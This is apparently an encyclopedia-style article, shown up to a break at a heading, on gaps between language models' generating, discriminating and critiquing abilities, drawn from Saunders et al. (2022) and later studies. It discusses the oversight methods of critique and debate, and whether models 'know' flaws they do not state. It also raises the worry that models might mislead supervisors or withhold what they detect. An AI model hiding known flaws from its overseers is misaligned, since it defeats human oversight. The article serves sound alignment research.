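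The smallest models usually gained nothing from checking their answers, even though some of those answers were right. This seems to conflict with the 2022 finding of a positive gap on every task a model could do at all. The likely explanation is that the 2022 models had learned to discriminate from many thousands of labeled examples. One exception is the smallest Qwen-2 model, with half a billion parameters, which gained 3.4 points with one method in another of the tests by Song and colleagues.

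When Song and colleagues used different models to write and to check, the gap grew with the capability of the checker and shrank with the capability of the writer. Better writers made errors that were harder to detect. Having a weaker model check a stronger one did not always improve the output, which matters for plans to have cheaper models supervise more capable ones.

#### Trivia and sudoku

The gap nearly disappeared on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers raised its accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Every Qwen-2 model tested either gained less than one point or got slightly worse. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that rechecking an answer doesn't give a model facts it hasn't learned.

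The trivia experiment measured a different ability from the one Davidson and colleagues tested, which may explain why the results appear to contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues tested whether models could recognize a right answer that someone else supplied. In the trivia experiment, the right answer had to appear among the model's own attempts, next to wrong answers that the same model had given enough probability to generate. A model could therefore do well on the first test and gain nothing on the second. Differences in the models and prompts may also be part of the explanation.

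The pattern was different for sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers raised accuracy to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. A sudoku solution is easy to check in principle, but the model still has to go through the rows, columns and boxes without making a mistake. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many examples of checked mathematics in pretraining but few of checked sudoku. The theoretical difficulty of a task therefore doesn't determine how large a particular model's gap will be.

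### Whether evaluation is generally easier

Several researchers treat the ease of checking as a general principle. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2022 paper, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation, and that oversight should take advantage of this. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the more limited claim that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. For instance, engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick.

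The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the intuition that verification is easier than generation comes from a biased sample of problems. The usual mathematical example is NP, but that class contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Comparing P with NP therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy. His counterexample is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually halt. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can correctly determine whether every program halts.

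Similarly, anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to verify that it has exactly two prime factors. But in both examples, the producer knows something the verifier doesn't. If the producer also shares the two primes, the verifier can check the product almost at once. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

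Paul Christiano made this point in reply to Wentworth, arguing that the intuition rests more on everyday experience than on complexity theory. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewers find their job easy only because they don't have to catch every error. Verification gets much harder when the verifier must be right in every case, especially when an adversary is looking for a case that will fool her. He thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure.

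Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is harder than writing secure software, because a defender has to search everywhere for a weakness that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But he argued that a weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that AI systems could help by doing so. He asked for examples of security flaws that remain hard to confirm even after someone has explained them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano thought researchers could still look for them in areas where the truth eventually becomes known. For instance, if a reviewer doesn't follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making the argument can demonstrate the flaw by breaking into the program.

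Christiano's argument applies to checking a flaw that someone has identified, which a critique makes possible, while Wentworth's applies to establishing that no flaw remains. A person can confirm and repair one flaw after another without ever knowing that none are left. A positive GD gap does not settle their disagreement, because a discriminator can select answers that are better on average and still approve the rare answer with a well-hidden flaw.

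Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For some tasks, there may be no form of assistance that is easier to evaluate than the answer.

#### Models that write better than they understand

West, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that generative models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house before one of them draws a final plan. When asked how many designs the story mentioned, it answered that there was only one.

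West and colleagues hypothesized that if a person and a model are equally good at producing answers to a task, the person should be substantially better at understanding them. They tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants write responses to tasks and, in another version of the same tasks, choose the correct response from several options. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models outperformed people at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Both models showed this pattern on seven of the datasets.

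Models had particular trouble when the errors in the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 always chose the correct summary of a news article when the alternatives were plainly off topic, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they contained less obvious errors. People were consistently accurate. This is a concern for oversight because a capable model's mistakes are more likely to be subtle than off topic.

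The results do not establish that models check worse than they write, because a model could be better at checking and still have a smaller advantage than people do. In the study's image experiments, separate recognition models were worse than people at matching pictures to descriptions, which fits the hypothesis, but they were still more accurate than the image generator, Midjourney, was at producing correct pictures. The two scores in the language tasks also have different meanings, since a written response counts as successful if people find it acceptable, while a choice must be the designated right answer.

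West and colleagues suggest that training may explain the pattern, because it rewards a model directly for reproducing text and only indirectly for understanding it. The two language models they tested are no longer current, so their percentages don't describe today's models. But the distinction between a model doing a task better than people and doing one task better than another still applies.

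### Whether training can close the gap

The simplest way to close a GD gap is to treat best-of-N as part of the generator. The system's output then already benefits from selection, but every answer takes more computation. Developers can avoid the extra computation by fine-tuning the model on its selected answers, so that it learns to produce answers of that quality on the first attempt.

Song and colleagues repeated this process with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. After two or three rounds, the gap was almost zero, and the larger models did not improve for more rounds than the smaller ones. In the two smaller models, the first round raised accuracy by more than the measured gap. Song and colleagues found that the extra gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, not from better mathematics.

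The models were still making mistakes when the gap closed. After several rounds, a single answer was more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right had fallen. On some questions, the models probably gave the same wrong answer every time. That left fewer sets containing both right and wrong answers, so the models had fewer chances to pick out a right answer by judging them. As in the worked example, the gap can be zero because a model's answers have become uniform, even if it is still better at judging answers than at producing them.

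Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, tried to bring the two abilities together more directly by training models to give a higher probability to answers that the same models judged to be correct. But a correct answer can be improbable simply because people rarely use it. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model is more likely to answer helium than oganesson, although both are correct. Training it to give both the same probability would make its answers less natural without making them more accurate.

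The researchers therefore corrected for how common each answer is. They compared the probability of an answer when the prompt asks for a correct one with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one:

corrected score = log(probability when asked for a correct answer) − log(probability when asked for an incorrect answer).

Suppose a model gives helium a probability of 40% when asked for a noble gas and 2% when asked for something that isn't one. The probabilities for oganesson are 0.1% and 0.005%. For hydrogen, which is not a noble gas, they are 5% and 10%. Without the correction, hydrogen ranks above oganesson. The corrected score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 20 for helium and oganesson and 0.5 for hydrogen. Both correct answers therefore rank above the incorrect one.

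Rodriguez and colleagues show that for an idealized, consistent speaker, this score equals the log-odds that the speaker considers the answer correct, plus a term that compares how readily it would name the answer if it thought the answer right and if it thought it wrong. The term disappears if the answer is equally easy to name in both cases. The correction is an approximation for language models because they are not consistent in this way, as the researchers acknowledge, and because they get little practice at giving wrong answers on request.

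The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt so that its corrected scores ranked them in the same order as its own judgments. They tested three models on instruction following, coding and classification. The correlation between the models' scores and their judgments rose by up to 27 points compared with the best earlier method. The scores also ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately, by up to 7.3 points, and the models' judgments did not get worse.

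Training can therefore narrow the gap, but these results do not show that it can eliminate it. Both figures come from the most favorable cases and measure how well the models rank a given set of answers. A model could improve on this measure by ranking unlikely answers better, while the answers it usually gives barely change. The method also relies on the model's own judgment. When the researchers knew which answers were correct, they left out pairs that would have taught the model the wrong order. When they did not know, a mistaken judgment could still push the model toward the worse answer.

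## Recognizing a bad answer versus saying what is wrong with it

A critiqueability score can pick out the better of two answers, but unlike a critique, it gives a person nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues measured how much of the discriminator's benefit remains when people have to rely on critiques instead. On summaries, some of the benefit was lost, and the loss was about the same for larger and smaller models. On three of the four synthetic tasks, answers selected using critiques were better than those selected using the discriminator.

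### Selecting answers by their critiques

The researchers put critiques on the same scale as the discriminator by using them to choose between answers. The model writes two answers to a question and one critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe a flaw it describes. The answer with the less severe flaw is chosen, and an invalid critique counts as no objection. C is the average quality of the answers chosen this way. On the synthetic tasks, an oracle replaces the person and only decides whether a critique is valid.

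There are two new gaps:

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

The GC gap is how much a model's answers improve when its checked critiques are used to select them. The CD gap is how much more they improve when the discriminator is used instead. The two add up to the GD gap. If single answers are right 60% of the time, answers chosen using critiques 68% and answers chosen using the discriminator 72%, the GC gap is 8 points and the CD gap is 4, so critiques give two thirds of the discriminator's improvement. A negative CD gap means that using critiques selects better answers than using the discriminator.

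Saunders and colleagues do not claim that this is the only reasonable definition of C. They chose it because it was convenient to measure.

### Why critiques should keep up

The researchers wanted C to reach at least G and ideally D. Their argument, which they call highly speculative, is about tasks that people cannot judge alone but can judge with valid critiques.

Suppose a model can write both secure programs and subtly insecure ones, but can't explain what is wrong with the insecure ones. Labelers who overlook the difference will reward both kinds, so the training signal is too weak to bring out the model's ability to write secure programs.

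C ≥ G is easy to satisfy as measured, though, because critiques that carry no information produce a gap of zero, as does a discriminator that picks at random. A positive GC gap therefore means that the critiques contain some useful information, but not that they can explain every difference between the model's good and bad answers.

Closing the CD gap is more ambitious. If a model could explain what is wrong with each of its poor answers, people could see through the misleading ones. Saunders and colleagues think this could be "a substantial step towards solving technical alignment".

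On hard tasks, critiques could be more trustworthy than the discriminator, even if the discriminator does better on tasks where researchers can check the answers. Developers who train only against the discriminator's scores could therefore miss problems that critiques would reveal. The discriminator learns from human labels, so it will approve code with a kind of security hole that no labeler knows about. A critic might still point out the hole, because a person who has never heard of it can confirm it once the critic describes it.

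Saunders and colleagues also see a reason to prefer critiques even when good labels exist. Results are sometimes slow or expensive to observe, so developers may be tempted to train on a substitute. It is also hard to predict how a system trained only on outcomes will behave in new situations, and steps that people can follow give them more evidence for judging this.

Critiquing (C) may not always catch up with discrimination (D). Saunders and colleagues expect it to fall short when a judgment rests on statistical hints that are usually right but hard to justify, and they are unsure whether the gap would close completely even for mathematical proofs.

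### Four tasks with exact answers

The researchers used synthetic tasks to compare generating, discriminating and critiquing without relying on fallible labelers. For each task, they specified what a critique has to state.

| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as a critique | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | In 505579 + 900050 = 1505629, the sixth digit from the right should be 4 |
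| 3-SAT | Find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy | "Not g, or f, or a" fails when g is true and f and a are false |
| Alphabetizing | Put a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order | "Evolve" stands before "estimate" |
| Reading comprehension | Answer several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | The answer to question 2 should be A |

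The reading questions come from RACE, an existing collection of passages with questions. The researchers chose tasks in which a critique is easier to evaluate than a whole answer, and adjusted details such as the number of digits so that the tasks were difficult but possible for most models.

Whether a critic has to solve part of the base task depends on the task. In 3-SAT, it can name an unsatisfied clause without knowing any set of values that would satisfy the whole formula. In reading comprehension, it has to supply the right answer to one of the questions.

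The models were trained to critique on 50,000 examples per task, all of them about wrong answers. None of the examples showed a case with nothing to criticize, so the oracle was used to filter out baseless objections.

### What the 2022 study found

The gap between generating and critiquing (the GC gap) was positive on summaries and on the synthetic tasks, except where a model could not do the task at all. Using critiques to choose among several answers therefore generally gave a better result than generating a single answer.

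The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, where using the discriminator to choose answers worked better than using critiques, and negative for addition and reading comprehension. An appendix also reports a negative gap for alphabetizing, which the main list of results omits.

For summaries, the gap between discriminating and critiquing was about the same in models of every size. This is compatible with the finding that larger models write more helpful critiques, because their discriminators improved too. As models grew, choosing answers by critiques and choosing them by the discriminator may both have improved slightly relative to taking a single answer.

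On most of the synthetic tasks, the CD gap may have shrunk as models got larger, meaning that critiques improved more than the discriminator did, but on reading comprehension it grew. Critiques on that task already selected answers almost as well as an oracle could, so they had much less room to improve than the discriminator. Saunders and colleagues saw no consistent trend across the four tasks. They conclude that the gaps depend on the task and that it is unclear whether the CD gap can be closed in general, and they expect it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

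### What the checker contributes

The CD gap can be negative because C measures the model together with whoever checks its critiques, while D measures the model alone. A negative gap therefore doesn't have to mean that the model can name the flaw in an answer without being able to tell that the answer is flawed.

Suppose a model has produced two sets of answers to the same reading questions, one entirely correct and one containing a mistake, but can't tell which is which. As a critic, it can object to the answer it is least confident in from each set. The oracle rejects the objection to the correct set, and if it upholds the other objection, the better set wins. As a discriminator, the model has to guess without the oracle's help. Saunders and colleagues describe the critic as "trying out" critiques in which it has little confidence. They found that in reading comprehension, writing a good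 critique was easy compared with knowing when one was needed.

A simple calculation gives the size of the advantage. Take a mixed pair, with one right and one wrong answer, and suppose that the critic names a real flaw in half of all wrong answers, that the checker always rejects false critiques, and that a coin flip settles ties. Half the time the critic names the flaw and the right answer wins. In the other half neither answer has a valid critique against it, and the coin picks the right one half the time. The right answer therefore wins

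(1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75%

of the time. That is exactly as good as a discriminator that ranks 75% of such pairs correctly, so the CD gap is zero. Yet the critic has explained nothing about half of the wrong answers. The discriminator ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly, and the critic can have named the flaw in at most two thirds of those. A zero gap does not mean that the model explains every flaw it recognizes.

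To match a discriminator with 90% accuracy on mixed pairs, the critic would have to name the flaw in 80% of the wrong answers. If the checker makes mistakes, the general formula is

(1 + r − f) / 2,

where r is the share of wrong answers, and f the share of right answers, against which the checker upholds a critique. With r at 50% and f at 20%, the right answer wins only 65% of the time. An oracle keeps f at zero. A labeler who believes some false complaints does not, so C depends on the labeler's judgment as well as on the critic's.

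Saunders and colleagues accept that the checker's help inflates C relative to D, but they expect the effect to be small for larger models, because judging a critique is easier than finding one. They also consider this help a real benefit of keeping a person involved, since people who use critiques for oversight will also reject some of them. C is therefore a reasonable measure of how well assisted oversight works, but a poorer measure of how much of its own judgment a model can put into words.

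Critiques could even outperform the discriminator without outside help. Writing out an objection may help a model reach a better verdict, and a long critique uses more computation than a single "yes" or "no".

### Varying the critiques and the checker

To find out how much depended on the number of critiques and on the person, the researchers tried several variants of C on summaries.

| Critiques considered per answer | Who judges them | Result |
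|---|---|---|
| One (the standard C) | A person | Worse than the discriminator |
| Eight, all shown | A person, who goes by the most severe valid one | The best of the variants with a person, but apparently still short of the discriminator |
| The best of eight by helpfulness score | A person | Better than one random critique, worse than seeing all eight |
| One | The model's helpfulness score | About as good as the standard C |
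| The best of eight by helpfulness score | The model's helpfulness score | No clear gain over one critique |

Extra critiques should help because they give the critic more chances to find the flaw. If each critique had an independent 20% chance of naming it, a perfect checker would judge 60% of mixed pairs correctly with one critique and 92% with eight. But extra critiques also give the checker more chances to be wrong. If the checker accepted one false complaint in twenty, eight critiques would lead it to flag about a third of the right answers as flawed, and accuracy would fall from 92% to 78%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why using many critiques requires an accurate checker.

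On summaries, critiques did not seem to match the discriminator even when a person chose the most serious valid one out of eight, so the CD gap there evidently isn't just due to bad luck with a single critique.

The variants without a person come closest to a fair comparison with D, because neither side gets outside help. On summaries, replacing the person with the helpfulness score made little difference, although the results were noisy. Saunders and colleagues suspect that a similar replacement on the synthetic tasks would have turned the negative CD gaps positive. They could not easily test this because they had not trained the synthetic-task models to judge helpfulness. The oracle's help is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the negative gaps.

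Using critiques to choose among four answers worked better than choosing between two, but choosing among eight may have been worse than choosing among four. Larger models did not benefit more from the extra answers when critiques were used to choose, though they seemed to benefit slightly more when the discriminator was used. The researchers conclude that their critique models "do not make for robust discriminators". This is a warning for anyone who plans to train against critiques, because training selects for answers that avoid criticism much more strongly than choosing among eight does.

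### A test of two-step debate

In the simplest form of debate, one model answers a question, another criticizes the answer, and a judge approves the answer only if the critique is not helpful. Saunders and colleagues simulated this by using their largest model to write both the answer and the critique, and its score for the critique's helpfulness to replace the judge's decision.

The researchers used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries from the assistance experiment, where the misleading summary is known to be worse because of its planted flaws. The model wrote multiple critiques of each summary, and the researchers kept the highest helpfulness score among them. They then compared how often the honest summary had the lower helpfulness score of the pair with how often it had the lower critiqueability score.

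Helpfulness scores separated honest from misleading summaries better with more critiques, but they never matched the critiqueability score and appeared to be leveling off below it. On this task, a simple form of debate would probably provide a worse training signal than asking people directly whether an answer has flaws.

One reason may be that a helpful critique doesn't necessarily point out a serious flaw. In a published sample, a summary of measures against the coronavirus falsely claimed that a city was using a navy ship to move people away from hotspots. The critique that pointed this out scored 0.78 for helpfulness, while one calling the last sentence irrelevant scored 0.89. In another sample, a critique that corrected "principals" to "principles" scored 0.73. Labelers had marked all three as helpful, so the model was not wrong, but a judge relying on these scores would treat a spelling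 mistake almost as severely as an invented fact. Saunders and colleagues expect a model trained to predict severity to do better.

They add that the test did not cover the situation debate is intended for, in which people share a blind spot. Labelers probably missed flaws in summaries through occasional carelessness, and such errors average out in training. When people share a blind spot, their judgments of specific critiques might be less biased than their labels for whole answers. The researchers suggest testing this on artificial logic problems in which a model can easily learn to judge critiques but not answers.

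Debate may also be harder to get working than assisted human evaluation, because a person who reads several critiques can ignore the trivial ones, while an automated judge has to be reliable from the start.

### Later measurements

OpenAI described reducing the gap between discrimination and critique as a priority for its alignment research. Few researchers, if any, have since repeated the 2022 measurement in its original form. Later work mostly measures something related, often under a similar name.

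The closest thing to a follow-up is Jan Leike's informal report in the essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He calls the gap in the 2022 study "surprisingly small" and says his team then struggled to find a clean example of it, both on toy tasks and on a set of programs made for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models. The essay gives no figures for the later attempts, so it is hard to know how large a gap his team could have missed.

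#### A version with planted flaws

In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described a different way to measure what he called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers take an answer and insert a subtle flaw. They train a model to distinguish the original from the flawed version and record its accuracy. Then they ask the model to criticize the flawed version and record how often it mentions the planted flaw. The gap is the difference between the two rates.

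This version gives the critic no credit for lucky ties, but a model with no ability at all would have a gap of about 50 points, because random guessing makes the discriminator right half the time and almost never leads the critic to name the flaw. Results from the two methods are not interchangeable. In the worked example, the discriminator is right 75% of the time and the critic names half the flaws, so the gap is 25 points under Leike's definition and zero under the 2022 one.

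Leike finds planted flaws attractive because researchers can make the task as hard as they like. They only need to know that one version of an answer is worse, not whether the answer is good. Filan objected that the discriminator might still learn to detect what looks like a problem instead of what is one. Leike replied that models could plant the flaws and people could verify the reason each one makes the answer worse, though he conceded that this would not strictly be ground truth.

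#### A gap for human values

*ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the term "discriminator-critique gap" for a test of how well models understand human values. The test gives models short texts and asks whether each one expresses a value such as power or benevolence. The discriminator score is the share of correct labels.

For the critique score, the model was given the correct label and asked to explain it, rewrite the text to express the opposite value, and rebut another interpretation. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores on a common scale, averaged over 13 values.

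| Model | Correct labels | Explanation score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 45.3 | 67.2 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 45.0 | 69.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 51.5 | 71.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 48.3 | 66.9 | 19.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that understanding of values declines as models grow, because the gap between label and explanation scores widens across the three Llama-2 models. But this result depends on using absolute differences. On average, the smallest model's explanation score was 21.9 points above its label score, and the largest model's was 20.3 points above. The absolute gap still grew, partly because the largest model labeled some values, such as conformity, much better than it explained them, and those differences also add to the gap.

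This gap has little in common with the 2022 one. The critic already has the right label, so it does not have to find anything, and no one selects answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two scores have different distributions, so a higher explanation score does not mean that a model is better at explaining than at labeling. For the same reason, it is unclear what the difference between the scores measures.

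#### Scoring the verdict and the explanation

Many evaluations of critics score only the verdict. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) asked models to analyze an answer's flaws before judging it, but graded only the verdict, on the assumption that a correct verdict usually comes with a correct analysis. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained critics to give feedback on code, then tested them on judging 350 GPT-4o answers, where they were competitive with stronger models. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports the accuracy of a critic's verdicts separately from how much its feedback improves another model's answers. Both measures are useful, but subtracting one from the other would not give a CD gap.

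There is evidence that a correct verdict is an unreliable sign of a correct explanation when the verdict is easy to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared verdicts with the reasoning behind them on mathematics problems and on choices between pairs of answers. In mathematics, correct results very rarely came from invalid reasoning, since a wrong argument is unlikely to produce the right number. This was more common in choices between two answers, where a random guess is right half the time. Wrong verdicts almost always came with wrong critiques, so the uncertainty is mainly about whether the critiques behind correct verdicts are sound.

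Some systems can detect errors but not locate them. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) tested a detector of false medical statements. The detector splits a response into simple factual claims, which should make its verdicts explainable. It had the second-best average detection score in a comparison on five datasets, but it located the errors no better than chance, often because it had never extracted the claim that contained the error.

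The same study found that some errors have no exact location. When an expert reviewed 18 naturally occurring false responses, only one had an error that could be cleanly marked in the text. Most of the responses reached the opposite of the correct conclusion, with no single phrase at fault. A benchmark that requires critics to point to the flaw will tend to leave such cases out, so comparing critics with discriminators on the remaining cases may understate the gap between them.

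Conversely, models sometimes seem able to locate the relevant sentence but not to tell whether it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one of its datasets, the passage the models cited as evidence overlapped with the actual error in 69% of the flawed notes on average. But the models often declared both notes in a pair faulty. In 38% of those failures, they had cited the relevant sentence in both notes, although it was wrong in only one.

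Such a model would choose badly between the two notes unless an oracle rejected its false complaint about the sound one. This matches the 2022 result for reading comprehension, where writing a critique was easier than judging when one was warranted.

*Solver to System* (2026) found a similar division in tests where the code, the mathematics and the written description of a scientific simulation could disagree. Once they had detected a conflict, newer Qwen models were better than older ones of similar size at naming which part disagreed with the others, but their false-alarm rate did not improve. Models can therefore get better at naming flaws without getting better at deciding whether there are any.

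How often a model names an error also depends on the instructions. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acted as judges in cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but under ordinary instructions they explicitly corrected it only 9% of the time. When the instructions made correction a duty, the rate rose to 25%, and for Claude Opus 5 it rose from 53% to 84%. A model that ruled correctly may have remembered the case rather than detected the error. Still, testing critique with a single prompt may underestimate a model's ability to name errors.

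Comparing how well models explain errors with how well they do the task itself comes closer to measuring the GC gap. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, models located the error in a student's solution less reliably than they solved the problem. Showing them a corrected version of the student's own work helped more than showing them a standard solution, especially with smaller models, but did not eliminate the difference. However, the models were judging students' mistakes, while the 2022 measure of the GC gap concerns a model's own.

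#### Rewarding both at once

Some developers now include the explanation in the training signal. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains reward models that list their reasons before choosing between two answers. The reward is average precision multiplied by 1 if the choice matches the human label and by 0 otherwise. Average precision measures how well the listed reasons match those that people gave, with more credit for putting the matching reasons first.

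If people gave two reasons, and the first and third reasons on the model's list match them, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the matches are in second and third place, it falls to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. Average precision is multiplied by the score for the choice, so a correct choice with no valid reasons scores zero, as does a wrong choice with good reasons. The method trains models to give the reasons that people already give, so it helps less with flaws that people overlook.

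*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) works more like C. A critic has to support each claim with evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and the critique counts only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed limit on effort. A critic may also object that an answer omits steps the verifier would need to check it, so an answer can be challenged for being vague. The 2022 measure treats an answer as sound if nobody produces a valid critique of it, which can favor an answer too vague to refute.

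## When a model can be said to know about a flaw

In its summary of the 2022 study, OpenAI claims that its models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". Saunders and colleagues write more cautiously in the paper's abstract that large models "may still have relevant knowledge" of this kind, and they often put "know" in quotation marks. The word matters because OpenAI was thinking of models that might mislead their supervisors or hide information. A model that identifies a flaw and leaves it out of its critique would be a small instance of that, but a model that merely gives poor scores to a certain style of writing would not.

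### From the gap to unstated knowledge

Saunders and colleagues do not spell out the inference from the CD gap to unstated knowledge, but it needs roughly four premises:

1. The discriminator's score tracks flaws.
2. It does so through information about the flaw itself.
3. The critic has the same information.
4. The critic's failure to name the flaw is not an accident of sampling or training.

If all four hold, the model knows something it does not state.

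There is good evidence that the score tracks flaws. Labelers preferred the summaries that the discriminator selected, and on the synthetic tasks an oracle confirmed that the selected answers were more often right. But these results are averages, and a discriminator can usually choose the better of two summaries while always missing one particular kind of flaw. The averages therefore do not establish that it detected the flaw that a given critique failed to mention.

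#### Whether the score reflects the flaw itself

Saunders and colleagues suggest one way a discriminator could succeed without information about any flaw. It might recognize from the writing style which labeler wrote an answer, and predict a flaw because that labeler's answers often have them. The answers in the gap experiment came from a model, but the model had learned by imitating many labelers, so its samples could vary in style in the same way. If careless labelers tend to write short, vague sentences, the discriminator can rate such answers lower and often be right. But it would have no flaw to describe in a critique, because resembling a careless labeler's work is not a flaw in a summary.

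They offer this as a reason to expect a persistent gap on realistic tasks but did not test it. It would help explain why Jan Leike's team later struggled to find a clean gap on toy tasks, where style probably offers fewer clues. But two of the 2022 results suggest that labelers' styles do not fully explain the gap. The CD gap was also positive on 3-SAT, which involved no labelers. And in the simulated debate, the same labeler wrote both the honest and the misleading summary in each pair, so recognizing the labeler could not help tell them apart, yet the critiqueability score still separated them better than the critiques did. This second result is less clear because the critiques' scores ignored severity and a labeler may write differently when planting an error.

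Even real evidence of error may not point to any particular error. Suppose a summary makes ten claims and the model gives each an independent 10% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Suppose a model reads two summaries of ten claims each. It gives each claim in the first a 10% chance of being wrong, and each claim in the second a 1% chance. If errors are independent, the first summary has about a 65% chance of containing an error and the second about 10%. The model has good reason to prefer the second summary, yet any single objection it could make to the first would probably be wrong. If the first summary had fifty such claims instead of ten, the model could be more than 99% sure it contained an error and still have no objection with more than a 10% chance of being right.

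This is the difference between knowing that some claim is false and knowing of some claim that it is false. If F(x) means "claim x is false" and K means "the model knows that", the two are

K(∃x F(x)) and ∃x K(F(x)).

A good discriminator only needs to detect that an answer is flawed, but a good critic needs to identify the flaw. Something similar might explain the gap on 3-SAT, if the model combines weak signs of an error across many clauses without identifying which clause fails.

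#### Whether the critic has the same information

Saunders and colleagues expected the critic to have access to the same information as the discriminator because they had trained one network for both tasks. The format of the training examples makes this more plausible. Each example gave the passage, the question and the answer, followed by a line asking whether there were any critiques and requesting one if so, and then "Yes" and the critique. The critiqueability score comes from the probability of "Yes" at that point, so the model has already processed all the text that determines the score when it starts to write its critique.

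But the critic may be unable to use all the information the discriminator uses. A network that can turn its internal state into a yes-or-no judgment must learn further steps to turn that state into a sentence naming the missing detail. Davidson and colleagues found a clear example with their invented facts. At one stage of training, their models could confirm a fact when someone proposed it but could almost never state it, although both tests used the same network. Joint training therefore makes it likely that the two tasks share information, but it doesn't ensure that the critique task can use it.

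#### Whether better sampling or training would close the gap

On summaries, more and better critiques narrowed the shortfall but did not remove it, so one unlucky critique cannot explain it. Eight critiques are still a small sample. If a certain flaw appears in 5% of a model's critiques, there is only a 34% chance that it will appear in at least one of eight, and raising that chance to 95% would take 59 critiques.

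Training is a more serious alternative explanation. The 2022 critic learned only by imitation, which Saunders and colleagues list as a limitation because similar models had benefited significantly from reinforcement learning. The critic also had about half as many training examples as the discriminator, on both summaries and synthetic tasks, though its job is probably harder. And imitation trained it to write something a labeler might have written about the answer, an objective that doesn't favor the particular flaw that raised the critiqueability score.

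The 2022 results therefore support a weaker claim than OpenAI's. The discriminator's scores contained information about summary quality that the critiques, as the researchers trained and sampled them, did not convey. It is still unclear whether any of that information was knowledge of a specific flaw.

### Why a critique may be missing

OpenAI's phrase "can't or don't" covers situations that need different remedies. The Minecraft summary, which places the story in a medieval kingdom and doesn't mention the video game, can illustrate these situations.

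The model may have detected only something that correlates with the flaw. It might score the summary poorly because the summary reads like careless work, without connecting King Steve with Minecraft. Asking it to disclose more would not help, because it has no information about the omission.

Or the model may respond to the flaw itself but be unable to put its judgment into words. Saunders and colleagues compare this with telling cats from dogs. Most people can do it at a glance but would find it hard to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat rather than a dog. They are responding to the animal rather than to an accidental clue, but their judgment may combine many small features, none of them decisive. Recognizing that a summary misleads through its emphasis, even though every sentence is literally true, might be similar.

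Finally, the model may be able to state the flaw but not do so. It might identify Steve correctly if someone asked who he is, yet write a critique about the narrator's age. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* provides evidence of something like this, since models corrected planted legal errors more often when the instructions made correction a duty. They could probably already have named some of the additional errors they corrected, although the stricter instructions may also have led them to look harder.

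The CD gap looks the same in all of these cases. Asking the model directly about the flaw can help to distinguish them, but the question also gives the model information. If a model agrees that Steve comes from a video game, it may have recognized this only because the question mentioned it, and the fact may have played no part in the original score.

When OpenAI published its summary, readers disagreed online about how worrying the gap was. One pointed out that people also notice that something is wrong before they can say what, and that nobody can explain an error without first noticing it. On this view the gap is partly reassuring, because the model may simply not have the knowledge yet, rather than be hiding it. Another reader objected that on addition and reading comprehension, explaining errors had gone better than spotting them. But an oracle had thrown out the critic's bad guesses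 on those tasks, which weakens the objection.

Another reader thought the model must already have the knowledge, because a somewhat larger model can explain what a smaller one only detects. That inference is doubtful, since the larger model may simply have learned more. The reader expected ordinary techniques to bring the knowledge out, such as sampling many critiques and keeping the best, or having the model start from the suspicious quotation and reason step by step, and thought the gap would be interesting only if it remained after all of them. The reader was right that sampling can never prove the knowledge is absent. One critique that names the flaw shows that the model has it, but even a thousand that miss the flaw may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

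### Eliciting latent knowledge

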